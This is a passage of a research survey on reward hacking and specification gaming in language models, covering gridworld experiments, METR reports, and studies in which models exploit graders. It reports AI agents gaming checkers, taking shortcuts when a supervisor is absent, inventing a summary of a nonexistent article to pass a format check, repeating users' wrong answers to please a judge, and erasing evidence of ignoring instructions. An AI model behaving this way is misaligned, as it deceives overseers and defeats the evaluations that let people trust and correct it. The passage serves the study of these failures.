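A second experiment used trivia questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model repeated the user's error 3.1% of the time, but optimising it for a judge that rewarded agreement raised the rate to 37.7%. When 256 expert labels on ordinary answers were used to correct the judge, optimising for it still gave an error rate above 33%. With 256 labels on envelope samples, the rate fell to 2.1%. The researchers restricted the model to two answers per question to calculate the optimum exactly. Ordinary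 training only approximates that optimum, and a developer can't usually verify how far the judge is from the true reward, so the theorem is more useful for guiding sampling than as a guarantee.

### The cost of trusting a cheap simulator

An automatic checker can be entirely correct and still leave out most of what the designer wants. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, measures this in the design of genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a cell carry out a simple logical function. A program can verify that a circuit computes the right function, but thousands of circuits may pass, and some work much better than others. Designers therefore rank them with a simulator. Fidelity regret is the loss from using a cheap simulator for this instead of a more detailed one, called the reference:

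fidelity regret = best reference score − reference score of the cheap simulator's top design

This is ordinary regret with the reference score as the true reward. Flynn divides it by the range of reference scores, so the best available design has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. Because the number of designs is finite, he could calculate it exactly by scoring all 21,362 combinations of gates from five libraries of measured parts for three organisms.

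Across 72 combinations of library, circuit type and physical property, the average fidelity regret was 0.369. It was at least 0.5 in 25 cases and zero in only six. Regret varied greatly by property. For one yeast library, it averaged 0.113 for the circuit's signal quality but 0.801 for the burden on the cell's growth. The simpler simulator does not represent that burden, so designs chosen with it often use gates that slow growth. A checker that verifies only the logical function does worse on average. It gives every valid design the same score, and choosing among them at random has an expected regret of 0.541.

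Flynn then had language models propose designs, without changing the models. When they received the low-compute simulator's score after each attempt and could revise, average regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. It didn't rise when the models generated more designs and the one with the highest simulator score was selected. More capable models had slightly higher regret. Claude Opus 4.5 found the design with the highest simulator score in 86.4% of runs, compared with 60.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and its regret was 0.053 higher.

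In a control experiment, harder optimisation was harmful only where the simulator supplying the reward was wrong, which supports the view that the reward is at fault. For one circuit, Flynn scored the same proposals on two properties. The design the simulator ranked highest was poor for growth but the best possible for separating the circuit's on and off signals. As the search continued, regret for growth rose from 0.558 to 0.674, while regret for signal separation fell from 0.313 to 0.199.

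Cautious planning did not help much. Flynn tried several risk-averse rules on variants of the low-compute simulator. Of 608 selections, 61 were better than the ordinary choice, 137 were worse and 410 were the same. The correlation between disagreement among the variants and the actual loss was only 0.09, as we would expect if the variants all leave out the same thing.

A simpler remedy, spending 34% of the computing budget on re-scoring the low-compute simulator's top designs with the reference, worked better. It reduced excess regret to 0.016, compared with 0.305 for the low-compute simulator alone and 0.034 for the reference alone. Flynn chose the 34% using the same data on which he tested it, so it may work less well for other libraries. The reference is also a simulator, built from laboratory measurements of single gates, and nobody has measured the complete circuits. In the worst case,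 regret fell from 0.999 to 0.123 when he took the order of the gates into account, so the individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

### Language models in the safety gridworlds

Regret is easier to interpret when the environment is small enough to inspect. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments from 2017, into text for language models. In five of them, the reward the agent receives, called the observed reward, differs from a hidden score for what the designer wants. Three examples are:

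- **Absent Supervisor:** a shortcut crosses a tile that costs points only when a supervisor is watching. The designer wants the agent to avoid it always.
- **Tomato Watering:** the agent should water plants, but it can use a bucket that makes them all look watered.
- **Boat Race:** the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The designer wants complete laps of the track.

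The models tested were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before answering. Each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
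| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps as reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward. The evidence for this is weak, because the prompts described only the map, the model's own symbol and the available moves, not the goal or the reward. A model that takes the shortcut because it wasn't told about the penalty gets the same scores as one that exploits the supervisor's absence. Good scores can also be accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well in an environment that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

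Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct that the goal was to complete laps raised its hidden score in Boat Race from −9.1 to 22.0. That is still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without any instructions, so not knowing the goal was only part of the difficulty.

The training experiments are more informative about proxies. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four did badly and showed no comparable gap between observed reward and hidden score. After training on Boat Race, the two largest went back and forth over a single arrow tile, earning an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. Training worked well in an environment where the reward matched the goal.

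Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. A longer record of past moves, finer-grained credit for individual steps and a bonus for randomness also failed to help. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models settle on the first rewarding strategy before they find the intended one. Their figures suggest an additional reason in Boat Race, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 for completing laps and the trained models earned 22 by going back and forth. With so small a difference in reward, training would only weakly favour laps even once an agent discovered them.

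### Reports on frontier models

METR, which evaluates AI systems, drew attention to reward hacking in leading models with its June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which mainly concerned OpenAI's o3 on software tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists the kinds of exploit in METR's reports, including taking advantage of visible tests, reusing stored answers and interfering with the timer that measured performance. It warns against combining such reports into a single rate, because the frequency depends on the task, what the model can inspect and what the evaluator counts as reward hacking.

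*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether instructions would stop this behaviour in five models, using scenarios adapted from METR and another research group. o3 exploited the scoring by far the most, often even when instructed not to. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 exploited it less than Claude 3.7. Another language model judged the results, so some classifications may be wrong.

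The problem continued into 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with the companies' participation. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, one Anthropic agent exploited loopholes even though its instructions prohibited cheating and workarounds, and an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software and then erased the evidence. METR's researchers did not yet consider this cause for alarm.

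In these cases, the designer had already said what she did not want, so a missing statement of intent can't fully explain the behaviour. But a general instruction such as "don't cheat" leaves open what counts as cheating. To tell whether a model misunderstood the designer's intention or disregarded it, we need tests in which that intention is plain.

### Understanding the intention and acting on it

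*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model must complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. In another, it records sales and can reach its quota only by including invalid ones. In a third, the model reads in its prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer.

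Every frontier model tested exploited the scoring in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that a file was empty, read the scoring program, and saw that it checked only the format of the answers. The model then invented a summary of an article that did not exist, when it could have honestly reported that the file was empty.

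Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Trained models also mentioned the flaws in the scoring more often, but they may have noticed more flaws or just written down more of their reasoning. Some of the earlier models were not skilled enough to exploit the more complicated settings.

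Another comparison within one family of models gives a similar result. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test of tool-using agents in which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes this kind of comparison to separate the effect of training from other differences between models, such as general ability.

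Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then tried two ways of making the designer's wishes explicit:

- **Offering a way out.** The prompt told the model what to do if a task was impossible, such as skipping it. This greatly reduced exploitation by OpenAI's models and Grok, but had no effect or slightly increased it for the others. In the setting with the empty file, the rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok, at 7%.
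- **Forbidding the exploit.** The prompt described the specific behaviour to avoid. This reduced exploitation for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It almost disappeared in the sales setting, but fell much less in the coding settings.

Stating the intention therefore helps, sometimes a great deal. But the second method requires the designer to know about the exploit in advance, and she usually doesn't. A designer who forgot about lava couldn't have written an instruction to avoid it. The researchers therefore expect weaker effects in real use. They also acknowledge that some settings may be ambiguous, although in most settings at least one model rarely used the exploit, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough. Most of the models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

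Understanding how the reward works does not always lead a model to exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separately measures whether a model can explain the gap between a checker's score and a correct solution, and whether it exploits that gap. In its coding environment, only models that showed some of this understanding when asked directly exploited the checker. Yet Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the highest understanding score in one comparison (0.82), exploited the checker less than the other instruction-tuned models, at a rate of 0.48. The researchers think its safety training partly suppressed the behaviour. If so, teaching a model how to behave can reduce exploitation without removing the knowledge that makes it possible, but a single model is weak evidence for this.

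*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that training a model on an automatic checker can lead it to find shortcuts in logic problems. Its test changes a problem in ways that should not matter and looks for answers that become inconsistent. This can reveal a shortcut, but not whether the model represents it as a shortcut in its reasoning.

These findings complicate the proposal to treat a reward as evidence of what the designer meant. An agent that uses inverse reward design (IRD) plans with the reward it infers, so better inference normally leads to better behaviour. A language model may be able to infer the intention from its prompt, but the reward used in training has already shaped its behaviour. If that reward favoured exploits, better inference alone may not stop them.

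### Inferring what a model has learned to pursue

A model may not act on its stated understanding, so a developer might want to infer its objective from its behaviour. Bou and colleagues' Alignment Auditor is meant to do this by inferring which reward would explain how a trained model's responses differ from the original model's. IRD instead infers which reward the designer had in mind.

The answers can differ even if both methods work perfectly. Suppose a developer trains a model on the judge that rewarded complete medical notes. An audit of the model should find that it favours notes with many vital signs, including invented ones. The audit would not reveal that the developer wanted accurate notes, so she would have to compare the inferred objective with her own wishes to see the error.

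The less toxic models that Bou and colleagues audited had learned from a toxicity classifier, so they could check their inferences against that classifier. They divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior for Llama-3.2-1B narrowed in every round, and its predictions of which response came from the trained model improved. The further a response lay from the data used for the inference, the more the plausible rewards for it varied, with a correlation of 0.989.

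The average inferred reward was then used to train the original model again. With the reward from the first round, the new model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or stopping abruptly, so the inferred reward had become another flawed proxy. With the rewards from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as it did in training on the classifier itself, and the responses stayed fluent and relevant. Retraining is a stricter test of an inferred reward than predicting preferences, because optimisation exposes errors that ordinary responses do not.

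A narrow posterior does not prove that the inferred objective is right. In one comparison, inferring the reward over several rounds gave a far narrower posterior than inferring it in one, but similar accuracy. Bou and colleagues take this as a sign that the method had resolved more of the ambiguity, but it could also mean that the method had become overconfident. They consider only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and Mindermann and colleagues' agent became confidently wrong when the true reward did not have the form it assumed. The evidence so far comes from models with at most eight billion parameters and from single responses, which in the toxicity tests were about 20 tokens (roughly 15 words) long. On a dataset about helpfulness, a less clear-cut goal than avoiding toxicity, the inferred reward identified the preferred response only about 73% of the time.
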